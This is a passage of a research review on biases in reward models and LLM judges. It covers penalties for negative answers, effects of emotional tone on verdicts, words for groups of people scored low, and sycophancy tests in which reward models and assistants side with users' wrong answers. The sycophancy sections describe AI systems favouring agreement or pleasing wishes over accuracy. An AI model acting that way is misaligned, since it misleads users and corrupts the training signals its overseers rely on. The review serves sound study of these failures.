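| "Worst", any length | Nothing is objectively worst | 7.7 | −16.0 | 23.6 |

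"Regret" scored 4.6 and "LIFE" scored 9.4, but they answered different questions. The gap of nearly five points could reflect a penalty for naming something bad, or it could come entirely from lower baseline scores on the "worst" question.

The last column removes that baseline by subtracting the lowest score on each question from the top score. The gaps for "worst" are still narrower, by about 3 to 5 points, so a lower baseline alone doesn't explain the difference. This is weak evidence, though, because the lowest-scoring strings are mostly fragments of program code, which may not be equally bad replies to each question. The search can also get stuck before it reaches the true maximum or minimum. And people might agree less about the worst thing ever than about the best, in which case no single answer to "worst" would deserve a very high score.

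Rankings within the "worst" question avoid most of these problems. Among the longer replies, the two with the highest scores, 7.7 and 7.5, both reject the question. One says that nothing is objectively worst, and the other that the matter is "never measurable". On "best", a reply naming love came first with 9.7, and one saying that there is no universal best thing came second with 9.3. A definite answer therefore ranked first for "best" but an evasive one ranked first for "worst", as we would expect from a reward model that avoids bad content. Christian and colleagues write that such results might reflect "a general avoidance of negative sentiments", including where a negative answer would be appropriate.

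Their caution is justified, partly because of where the searches started. The top reply to "worst" came from a string that already said that there is no objectively worst thing and that everyone has their own preferences, so it is not surprising that the search ended near there. The runner-up is more informative because it started from a neutral string, a row of x's. A similar row led to love on the "best" question, but the runner-up on "worst" didn't name anything bad.

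That is only one pair of searches on one small model. Christian and colleagues print only the two highest and two lowest results for each question, so a reply naming war or cruelty could have come third. The strings are also barely English. The second-highest result begins "PHD HERE" and includes "This famous response WINS", and the model may have been rewarding that claim. When the question asked for one word, the same model's highest-scoring replies were "regret" and "despair", which are direct answers.

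This model may also be unusually sensitive to unpleasant content. On the "greatest" prompt, it gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while a Llama-based model from the same developer gave its lowest scores mostly to broken bits of code. Even if the first model avoids unpleasant content, the second may not.

A general preference for hedging probably doesn't explain this. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which reward models scored an otherwise identical response higher when it stated a higher confidence number. It also cites a finding that reward models can rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. These results suggest a preference for confidence, but "What is the worst thing ever?" has no right answer, unlike a factual question, so declining to pick a worst thing may simply be a sensible reply.

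Adding a third answer to the crossed test would help separate these possibilities. After each pathology report, the reward model would also score a vague reply, such as "These results can mean different things for different people." Each report settles the diagnosis, so the vague reply is poor in both cases. If its score is closer to the true answer's after the malignant report than after the benign one, the reward model is favoring a reply that doesn't state bad news. The baselines cancel as before, and so does any bonus for the vague reply's wording, because the sentence is the same both times. But the test can't show whether the reward model raised the vague reply's score or lowered the true answer's.

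### How people rank the same things

None of this shows how a reward model should score "war" or "love". Christian and colleagues took their human standard from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two people, things or ideas from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. The site converts the choices into ratings using the Elo system from chess. The data covered 1,805,124 comparisons of 7,530 items by 12,515 users. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

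Reward models agreed only modestly with the human ranking. Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The average between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, so, ignoring ties, the two put a random pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time. Two reward models agreed with each other more, at 0.55, or about 78% of pairs, but the models still differed on which item came first. Five chose "Unconditional love", one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

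Tau was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest, but only 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest, slightly better than guessing. People put the Holocaust last of all 7,530 items, just below child pornography and child abuse, but most of the models placed it substantially higher.

A reward model that strongly penalized anything bad should have ranked the Holocaust last. The models seem to have made the opposite mistake on this item, which fits the flatter slopes among negative words. Once an item is clearly a poor answer to "greatest", their scores differ little between bad and atrocious. That may not matter much for best-of-N, which needs only the top answer, but it matters more when every available answer describes something bad and one of them is right.

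The difference between 0.19 and 0.08 could be partly luck, because tau between two unrelated rankings of 100 items has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The ten models aren't ten independent checks, because they all ranked the same items. The human ranking has problems too. EloEverything's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, which the reward models did not. Some items had thousands of comparisons and others only six. Some users may not have taken "Which do you rank higher?" to mean "which is greater?" The users' top five were the universe, water, information, knowledge and love, and the reward models gave the universe an average rank of 320.

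### Words for groups of people

Some of the largest disagreements between the models and people were over things that aren't bad. Users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The models also ranked many ordinary things much lower than people did, such as "electronics", which fell from 78th to 3,966th. But "Black people" fell much further, and the sums of the "best" and "worst" scores show a wider pattern. In the small Gemma model, the 20 lowest sums include "Jewish", "Africans", "Asians", "Arabs", "Germans" and "whites". Several other models have similar words near the bottom.

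A low sum means that a word scored poorly even as an answer to "worst". This is partly right, since no group of people is a good answer to that question. But if a model simply had negative associations with a group, the group's name should have scored well on "worst", as "war" does. Low scores on both questions suggest that the word itself lowers the score, whether the answer praises or condemns the group. Christian and colleagues call the result "linguistic erasure".

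Some models also have words for sexual violence among their lowest sums. These words are different because they would be reasonable answers to "worst". The models may be penalising the vocabulary of a terrible subject even when the question calls for it. If so, a true report of an assault could lose points for using words it needs, and the crossed test would have to include topics like this as well as tumours and lottery tickets.

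### More questions, and longer answers

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten models again in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 versions of the question, half of them negative. The negative versions asked for the "worst", "most terrible" or "most bad" thing, with slight variations in the other wording. This time the words came from lists that psychologists use to study values. One list contained words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends".

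On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. On negative questions, both differences reversed, as did the difference for words about care. These reversals confirm, over many more questions, that a word's score depends on the question it answers.

The Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than the Llama-based models did, both when asked for the greatest thing and when asked for the worst. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher on both questions. Part of a word's score therefore seems not to depend on the question, and the size of that part varies with the underlying language model. Because these results compare only two families of models, and all of these words name virtues, they can't show whether good words in general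 have an advantage over bad ones.

The 2026 study also relied on one-word answers. For longer replies, Christian and colleagues point to the earlier searches on the small Gemma model, which they call "preliminary evidence" that the findings extend to longer text. Reward models are trained on full responses, so a single word is an unusual input. The small Gemma model ranked "miraculous" above "miracle" as the greatest thing ever, although only the second is grammatical, and it might penalize grammatical errors more in a whole paragraph.

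*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on short and long versions of correct answers against incorrect ones, and found that length affected every model. One older model was no better than chance at picking the correct answer at normal lengths, but picked it at a high rate when it was long. Newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, sometimes favoured short wrong answers over correct ones. A full-sentence version of the "worst" question would have the same problem, because "War" takes one word, while explaining why nobody can name the worst thing ever takes a sentence or two. Unless the tester makes the two replies equally long, a preference for the explanation could just be a preference for length.

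## Cheerful and regretful tone around right and wrong answers

Full sentences, unlike single words, can report the same fact in different tones, as in "The pen costs $1" and "Regrettably, the pen costs $1." An early reward model scored positive replies higher. But judges from 2026 often choose the worse of two correct answers when the better one sounds emotional, even if the emotion is cheerful.

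### An early reward model that favoured positive replies

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, examined a small open reward model from OpenAssistant, with 435 million parameters. Its training data included the 160,800 preference pairs of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features, including whether the last reply was helpful, harmless or eloquent, and whether its sentiment was negative, neutral or positive. Revel and colleagues then fitted the regression

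score = prompt baseline + sum of (coefficient × feature) + error.

Because each prompt has its own baseline, the coefficients come from comparing the two replies to the same prompt.

The coefficient for sentiment was 0.77, so a positive reply scored that much higher than a neutral one when the other labels were equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference predicts that the positive reply is preferred about 68% of the time. Eloquence had a similar coefficient (0.81), while helpfulness (1.08) and harmlessness (2.09) had larger ones. Honesty, the label closest to accuracy, had a slightly negative coefficient (−0.17). This is weak evidence that the reward model preferred dishonest replies, because GPT-4 Turbo labeled about 95% of replies honest and based its labels only on the conversation.

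Most of the preference for positive replies did not come from HH-RLHF. An earlier version of the reward model, trained on three other datasets, already had a sentiment coefficient of 0.59.

These coefficients compare replies that differed in many ways. Positive replies may also have been longer, for example, and length was not one of the features. The sentiment label also mixes tone with how positive the content is, since a calm report of a death can count as negative. The label varied with the model that assigned it, too. When two smaller language models labelled 1% of the data, their sentiment and eloquence labels agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's much less than their harmlessness labels did. In the worst case, there was no correlation.

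Revel and colleagues also had the language model Mistral 7B rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, or about 1,600. Its instructions were to change only vocabulary and grammar, and to keep the meaning and intensity of every sentence. The sentiment label still changed for some replies. The share of pairs on which the reward model matched the human choice fell from 74% to 71%.

To find out which changes mattered, they looked for pairs where the reward model agreed with people before the rewriting but not after. A positive coefficient in this table means such a switch became more likely.

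| Change in sentiment after rewriting | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply became less positive | 0.117 | 0.001 |
| Preferred reply became more positive | −0.012 | 0.72 |
| Rejected reply became more positive | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| Rejected reply became less positive | 0.009 | 0.79 |

Both significant results fit a reward model that favours positive wording. The model was more likely to switch from the preferred reply to the rejected one when the preferred reply became less positive or the rejected reply became more positive. Changes in eloquence and coherence had no significant effect. Revel and colleagues say in summary that more positive rewriting increases the risk of disagreement with people, but the table shows this only for rejected replies.

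The size of the effect is less clear. Revel and colleagues treat the coefficients as coming from a logistic regression, which would mean that each of these changes multiplied the odds of a switch by only about 1.1. But the published standard errors are smaller than a logistic regression on 1,600 pairs can produce, so the coefficients may instead be changes in probability of about 12 and 10 percentage points, a much larger effect.

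### Adding emotion to the worse answer

The changes in tone in SEAL were a side effect of the rewriting, but CALM, a benchmark of judging biases that Ye and colleagues released in 2024, changed the tone on purpose. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and CALM measured how often a judge kept its original verdict. Zhou and colleagues point out that CALM covered only generative judges and could not separate biased judgments from mistaken ones, because it compared each verdict with the judge's own earlier verdict.

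JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark of twelve biases, includes reward models and uses human preference labels. For the sentiment test, they sampled 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of replies that people had compared. They left out pairs whose rejected reply was more than twice as long as the preferred one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed emotion from the preferred reply and added it to the rejected one, changing as little else as possible.

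Rewriting can accidentally make the worse reply better. In an example from a test of formatting, a user wrote "I want to argue with you", and the rewritten reply became a useful guide to debating. To catch such cases, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the two rewritten replies in each pair, and kept only the pairs on which it agreed with the original human label. For sentiment, 397 pairs remained, more than for any other bias checked this way. Two PhD students then examined 12 of these pairs. They initially disagreed about the order in one pair, but concluded that all 12 had the intended emotional wording and that the better reply was still better.

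The benchmark's measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate:

BSR = (pairs judged correctly before rewriting but wrongly after) / (pairs judged correctly before rewriting).

"Correctly" here means in agreement with the human label. The worse reply may be vague or unhelpful without being false, so this tests tone against overall quality, including accuracy.

For example, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with people on about 318 of the 397 original pairs. After the rewriting, it got about 15 of those 318 wrong, a rate of 4.7%, which was the lowest among the seven reward models. The table compares the sentiment rates with those for extra length and sycophancy, two other features that the rewriting added to the worse reply.

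| Judges | Sentiment | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models (7) | 4.7–14.9%, median 9.3% | 12.5–38.2%, median 22.2% | 10.5–20.5%, median 16.6% |
| Generative judges (11) | 3.0–51.4%, median 12.3% | 11.2–73.8%, median 36.2% | 8.1–50.3%, median 27.6% |

Emotional wording misled all seven reward models less often than extra length did, and six of them less often than sycophancy did. The generative judges varied far more. Adding emotion to the worse reply reversed 3.0% of Kimi-K2-Instruct's correct verdicts, the lowest rate, and less than 7% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For the four models fine-tuned specifically for judging, the rate ranged from 20.6% to 51.4%, with Prometheus-7B-V2.0 the highest.

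Some of these reversals are noise. Suppose tone has no systematic effect on a judge's scores, but any rewording moves them slightly up or down at random. When two replies have nearly equal scores, a rewrite will sometimes reverse their order. The Bias Sensitivity Rate counts the correct verdicts that become wrong but not the wrong ones that become correct, so even this judge would have a rate above zero.

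Zhou and colleagues also published the number of changes in each direction, but only for all the biases combined. For the same Skywork model, 288 correct verdicts became wrong and 243 wrong verdicts became correct. The net loss was 45 out of 3,004 pairs, or 1.5 percentage points, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The model's overall Bias Sensitivity Rate of 11.4% makes the damage look much greater. Other reward models showed a clearer bias. For Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2, 639 correct verdicts became wrong and 182 wrong verdicts became correct.

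The near balance for the Skywork model doesn't prove that it is unbiased either. The check removed pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong judge, could no longer identify the better reply. The remaining pairs may therefore be easier than the originals, which would correct some wrong verdicts and offset the effect of a bias. The check may also have removed some of the most revealing pairs, if emotional wording also skewed Gemini's judgments. The scores give some further evidence of a bias, because the better reply's average lead shrank for all seven reward models. For the Skywork model, it fell only from 9.15 to 8.54 points.

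The design also cannot detect a bias against emotional wording, because that wording is always in the worse reply. A judge with this bias would favor the better reply, get a low sentiment rate and appear robust, but it might reject a correct answer for sounding cheerful or sad.

### Adding emotion to the better answer

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added emotional wording to each answer in turn. They tested seven language models as generative judges, two from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Most typed decision models are language models fine-tuned for this purpose.

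The material consists of 150 mathematics and school science questions from CALM. GPT-4 Turbo had written two correct answers to each, one clearer and more coherent than the other, and then rewritten both in the four tones, with instructions to keep the content and length the same. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers because CALM's data always put the better one first.

They also accounted for verdicts that change by chance. Each judge received every original pair twice, which showed how often its verdict changed when nothing else did. They then calculated

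excess = share of verdicts that change with the new tone − share that change on repetition.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, almost never changed its verdict when a comparison was repeated, but changed 29% of its verdicts when one answer became emotional, so its excess was 29 points. The excess ranged from 29 to 38 points for the five judges from 2026 and from 24 to 39 points for the typed decision models. It was 17 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge.

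Nearly all of these changes happened when the emotional wording was on the better answer. The median judge from 2026 chose the better answer in 97% of the original pairs. This dropped to 30% when the better answer was made emotional, but was 99% when the worse answer was made emotional instead. The typed decision models likewise fell from 99% to 42% in the first case and stayed near 100% in the second. These judges mark emotional wording down, while the reward model in SEAL did the opposite with positive replies.

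GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only judge that both JudgeBiasBench and this study tested, and it behaved differently from the newer judges. Emotional wording on the worse answer made it choose that answer 5 percentage points more often. Emotional wording on the better answer reduced its choices of that answer from 87% to 71%, a smaller effect than in the newer judges. This pattern fits its fairly high sentiment rate of 22.3% in JudgeBiasBench. Some stronger judges' low rates in JudgeBiasBench may partly reflect a bias against emotional wording, which that test could not detect.

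The kind of emotion also mattered. The table shows how often the median judge in each group kept its verdict when the better answer was given each tone.

| Tone of the better answer | Generative judges from 2026 | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 56% | 67% |
| Sad | 25% | 31% |
| Angry | 20% | 38% |
| Fearful | 24% | 27% |

When the worse answer had the same tones, the judges kept at least 98% of their verdicts. A cheerful tone was therefore a disadvantage, but a smaller one than a sad, angry or fearful tone. The typed decision models showed the same pattern, with a cheerful tone lowering the probability of the better answer by 0.29 and a sad tone by 0.56. These judges would probably prefer a cheerful version of an answer to a sad version of the same answer, but Lukassen and colleagues did not test that pairing.

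### Is it the emotion that judges dislike?

Subtracting the changes on repetition doesn't remove the effect of rewriting itself, because a judge that gives the same verdict on identical text might still change it whenever the wording changes, whatever the tone. A rewrite in a neutral tone would be a good control. Another of Lukassen and colleagues' tests is a rough substitute. GPT-4 Turbo padded the better answer with redundant phrases, and the median 2026 judge then chose that answer 85% of the time, down from 97%. Emotional wording caused a much larger drop, to 30%, so rewriting alone is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

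A bigger problem is that emotional wording can make an answer less clear, and the better answers differed from the worse ones mostly in clarity. The better answers were plain and orderly, while many of the worse ones were already in an odd style. One works out the price of a pen in slang and calls the reader "dude", and another describes a walk across a zoo in pompous, overlong words. An emotional rewrite makes the better answer less plain, so a judge that then prefers the other answer may be responding to a real loss of quality.

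Some of the rewrites are also rude. An angry answer about the price of two cars begins with "Do I have to spell it out for you?" Most users would presumably dislike that, and a judge should be free to mark it down. The instructions told the judges to ignore the order and length of the answers and the assistants' names, but did not mention tone.

The reversals also suggest that the rewrites differ in quality. Some reversed nearly every judge's verdict, and others had almost no effect on any. Differences between prompts accounted for about 90% of the variation in the generative judges' reversals. Either some pairs are difficult for any model, or some rewrites change more than the tone. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same answers could settle this, and they did not collect any.

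The study therefore shows that emotional wording can outweigh a difference in clarity between two correct answers, but not that it can make a judge prefer a false answer to a true one. A false answer should be at a greater disadvantage than a merely confusing one, at least when the judge can tell it is false.

It is also uncertain whether reward models give emotional wording lower scores. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out because five of the nine CALM tests they used depend on showing two answers side by side, while a reward model usually scores each answer alone. The sentiment test would still work, since a tester could compare the scores of the plain and emotional versions. Scoring the same input twice would be a poor control, because a reward model normally gives it the same score each time. A neutral rewrite, or the double rewriting in RATE, would be more informative.

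SEAL's reward model and the newer judges may have produced different results because the tests differed, rather than because of a change over time. SEAL's data came from conversations, in which a warm reply is often appropriate, while CALM's questions were about arithmetic and science, where an outburst of joy or grief is strange. SEAL also measured a general shift from negative towards positive, while CALM compared a plain answer with a strongly emotional one. A judge could prefer mild warmth to coldness and still dislike melodramatic answers.

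A small effect of tone can matter even when it doesn't change the verdict. In the emotional-tone test, on roughly a fifth of the prompts, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 0.10. A developer who used these probabilities as rewards would train the policy on that difference in tone.

### Bad facts in neutral wording

None of these tests shows how a judge treats a bad fact in neutral wording. "The biopsy shows cancer" has no cheerful or regretful words to remove. A tone test could compare it with "I'm sorry to say that the biopsy shows cancer", but both sentences report the same bad news, so any penalty for that news cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other.

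If a judge's scores depend more on whether the news is good than on whether it is accurate, the judge can pass every tone test and still score a false reassurance above a true diagnosis.

Conversely, a judge that penalises sad wording may mark down true bad news even if it doesn't penalise the news itself, because people usually soften bad news with regret. Suppose regretful wording lowers an answer's score by s points, and the answer reporting cancer always contains it while the answer denying cancer is neutral. In the crossed test, s then acts like the wording bonus k. With an accuracy effect of 0.8, no valence effect and a regret penalty of 1.0, the true answer's lead after a malignant report is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. The judge would rank a blunt false reassurance above a gentle and correct diagnosis. A tester who didn't control the wording would measure a valence effect of 1.0, although all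 of it came from tone. Lukassen and colleagues found a heavy penalty for sad wording, which makes this a realistic concern for generative judges, but their sad answers were about mathematics and science, where sadness has no obvious purpose.

Combining the two kinds of test would separate these cases. After each pathology report, the judge would score neutral, regretful and cheerful versions of both answers, giving twelve scores in total. Comparing only the neutral versions would show the valence effect. Comparing versions of the same answer would show the effect of tone, which may reasonably depend on the report. For example, "Wonderful news, it's cancer" deserves a low score for tactlessness even when the diagnosis is correct, so a low score would not show that the judge was penalising the truth.

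## Agreement with the user

Whether a fact is good or bad news often depends on who hears it. If City beat Rovers, "City won" is welcome to a City supporter and unwelcome to a Rovers supporter. A judge can therefore favour answers that suit the person asking, even if it has no general preference for good news. Most tests of sycophancy look for one form of this, a preference for answers that match what the user already believes.

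Agreement is easier to test than content valence. The crossed test had to change the pathology report so that bad news was true in one case and good news in the other. To test agreement, a tester can leave the match report and both answers alone and change only the user's opinion, from "I think City won" to "I think Rovers won". Let a be the accuracy effect, and let g be the agreement effect, meaning the rise in score when an answer changes from contradicting the user to matching them. Let k be any bonus that "City won" earns for its wording. The true answer then leads by

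a + k + g if the user thinks City won

a + k − g if the user thinks Rovers won.

Half the difference between these leads is g. The wording bonus cancels because the same answer gets it both times, and a general bonus for good news would cancel too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, recommends varying the user's position this way on questions with a known answer, and measuring agreement separately from correctness.

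One remaining confounder is that the user's opinion repeats the words of one answer, so a reward model that scores such repetition higher will seem to reward agreement. Attributing the opinion to someone else ("My neighbour thinks Rovers won") controls for this, because the words stay the same but the opinion is no longer the user's.

### Agreement in human preferences

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, started with the human choices that reward models learn from. They sampled 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature x took the value +1, 0 or −1, and they fitted

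P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sum of weight × x),

with a prior that pulled every weight towards zero. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out data. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters managed about 72% after training on the same dataset, so the 23 labels captured a good deal of what it had learned.

Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response won. The effect was small, since no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A response that matched the user better, but was otherwise equal, would therefore win at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. When the researchers left out part of the data or one of the features, agreement with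 the user remained among the best predictors, though an authoritative manner sometimes predicted more.

The regression is not a clean test, because nobody varied the users' opinions. Users are often right, and in those cases the response that agrees with them is also the true one. The regression can separate agreement from accuracy only as well as GPT-4 could recognise the truth. Where GPT-4 failed to notice that a response was correct, the regression may have attributed the effect of accuracy to agreement.

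### Corrections against convincing agreement

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train its 2023 assistant, Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which the user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model scored bare corrections, corrections with an explanation, and replies that agreed convincingly with the user.

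The reply that agreed with the user beat the correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually lost to the correction with an explanation, but it won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

The 95% figure exaggerates the preference for agreement. It comes from comparing persuasive paragraphs that agreed with the user against bare corrections, which are less appealing regardless of which reply is true. Sharma and colleagues also used another preference model to pick the best of 4,096 samples for each agreeing reply, but did not do this for the corrections. They made the comparison uneven on purpose, to imitate a very capable model that had learned to flatter.

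The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but it covers the "hardest" misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated as likely to be true. These included the claims that the Sun is yellow when viewed from space and that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States. The preference model may have misjudged these claims too, which would be an error about the facts rather than a preference for agreement.

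The same preference model selected truthful replies more often when Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant promised to give them. So the model's errors without this exchange weren't all due to a lack of relevant knowledge.

In a best-of-N test, a version of Claude 1.3 instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception, and a judge selected one. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful reply still selected a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because none of the replies in those cases were truthful. The Claude 2 preference model selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time, so it chose a truthful one for only about a quarter of these misconceptions, although one was available for roughly three-quarters. However, Claude 2 decided which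 replies counted as truthful, and it was least reliable on these misconceptions.

The results were milder when the model writing the replies had no instruction to flatter. Choosing the best of up to 32 ordinary replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy, giving the user's wrong answer to a question and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The version with the request for truth still gave less sycophantic results. The formula predicts this pattern for a judge with a positive agreement effect and a larger accuracy effect, because such a judge rewards agreement but usually still scores the accurate reply higher.

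Sharma and colleagues also had five crowd workers compare each agreeing reply with an explained correction, without looking anything up. The workers tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, the experiment mainly shows how well people can spot a persuasive falsehood. People may be less impartial about their own affairs. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed their own conflicts with a sycophantic model rated its competence and integrity more highly.

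### Five newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* examined the same question in five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, and came closer to the clean test. The researchers added "I think the answer is…" to multiple-choice questions, followed by the right option or a wrong one. For their main results, they kept only the questions on which the reward model had ranked the right option first without any suggestion, which excludes the most obvious cases in which the model didn't know the answer.

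| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The first column of percentages should be 0% and the second 100%. Even the best of the five models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in nearly a quarter of cases when the user suggested the wrong one. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, did so in almost a third of cases.

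The shortfalls in the last column are odd because the user was endorsing an answer that the reward model had already ranked first. A preference for agreement can't explain why DeBERTa then dropped that answer 40% of the time. Its rankings seem so unstable that an extra sentence can change them, and this instability may also account for some of its 63.3% rate. The result for AllenAI-Llama-8B is much clearer, since it almost never dropped a right answer when the user supported it but did so more than half the time when the user preferred another answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how much of each rate is noise.

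The rates also varied a lot between datasets. In the next table, the first number in each cell is how often a wrong suggestion replaced a right answer. The second is how often a right suggestion corrected an answer that the reward model had got wrong on its own.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC (school maths) | MMLU (academic subjects) | BigBench (mixed tasks) | PlausibleQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
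| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 / 35.3 | 21.9 / 45.2 | 36.5 / 57.0 | 19.5 / 36.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 / 50.2 | 23.9 / 43.4 | 30.5 / 35.9 | 11.7 / 27.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 / 69.1 | 34.6 / 35.5 | 54.5 / 65.9 | 33.6 / 18.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 / 96.3 | 50.0 / 82.6 | 55.4 / 78.0 | 26.5 / 70.1 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 86.9 / 61.1 | 55.3 / 27.8 | 68.7 / 41.2 | 58.4 / 43.9 |

On school maths, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the user's answer about half the time, whether it was right or wrong. On PlausibleQA it rejected 88% of the wrong suggestions. These rates depend on the gap between the scores of the two answers as well as on the size of the agreement effect. A suggestion worth two points reverses a lead of one point but not a lead of three, so wrong suggestions could succeed four times as often in maths even if agreement earned the same bonus on both datasets. Comparing the size of the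 effect would require the differences in score, but the published rates count only reversals.

Following the user can be useful. AllenAI-Llama-8B was easily misled, but it also benefited most from correct suggestions. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) notes that following a correct belief may be appropriate updating rather than sycophancy, and recommends testing with both correct and incorrect beliefs.

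### Pleasing the user or believing them

A user's opinion is also evidence about the answer. For example, a user might answer four-option questions correctly 70% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong option at random. This user says B with probability 0.7 if B is correct and 0.1 if A is correct, so "I think it's B" makes B seven times more likely relative to A. A reward model that had favoured A by 3 to 1 should now favour B by 7 to 3. If A is correct, the model has sided with a wrong suggestion without any tendency to please. Keeping only the questions that the model got right before it saw the user's opinion doesn't rule this out, because it can rank the correct answer first without being at all sure of it.

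Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argued in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) that much of sycophancy on factual questions is an excess of this ordinary process. On their account, language models give too much weight to claims in the prompt, and the user is just one source of those claims. They tested assistants rather than reward models. The main experiments used Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on questions that each assistant could answer correctly. They added one sentence supporting a wrong option and varied whom they attributed it to.

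The assistants adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when it came from the user. They followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, assistants that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. A model that sought only the user's approval should have sided with the user, so approval can't be the whole explanation.

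In another experiment, the assistant's instructions said either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same influence in both cases. The assistants understood who would see the answer, because they used this information correctly in a separate task where points depended on whether the user received the response.

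The audience result is weaker evidence than it looks. If training has rewarded agreement thousands of times, a model may agree out of habit, with or without an audience. The experiment counts against the idea that assistants calculate whom to please in each conversation, but not against the idea that a reward model that favored agreement made them agreeable in the first place.

Other results suggest that the two behaviours are linked. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98%. For half of the questions in this comparison, the assistant's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy was a failure to accept corrections.

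Shapira and colleagues also studied the weights of two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Llama then gave in to the user on 37.5% of new questions, down from 57.4%. Both models also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when the source was correcting a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search for influential weights using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the weights they found in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. That overlap is well above the roughly 1% they found with a search based on plain factual recall, but below the 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen they found by repeating the sycophancy search with different examples.

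Some evidence points the other way. The four assistants followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another person without credentials. A friend's guess should be about as reliable as the user's, so the assistants seem to give the user's claims slightly more weight just because they are the user's. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's opinion swayed language models but that the user's stated expertise made hardly any difference. A model weighing evidence should have given more weight to users who claimed expertise.

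The most telling results come from prompts that replaced the user's belief with a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. Qwen followed wishes on 73.6% of questions and stated beliefs on 51.3%. For Llama the rates were nearly equal, at 57.7% and 57.4%. Over-trusting evidence can't explain why the models followed wishes, because a wish is not evidence about which answer is true.

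Some of the wishes were close to instructions, so compliance remains a possible explanation alongside pleasing the user. One wish was "Please let it be" followed by the wrong option, and an assistant may comply with that as it would with a request to write in French. A short system message that told the model to check claims before agreeing cut Llama's rate to 4.3% for wishes but only to 21.8% for beliefs, so the two seem to influence Llama in partly different ways. Removing the 1,000 weights still reduced the effect of both, although the researchers had not used any wishes to find those weights.

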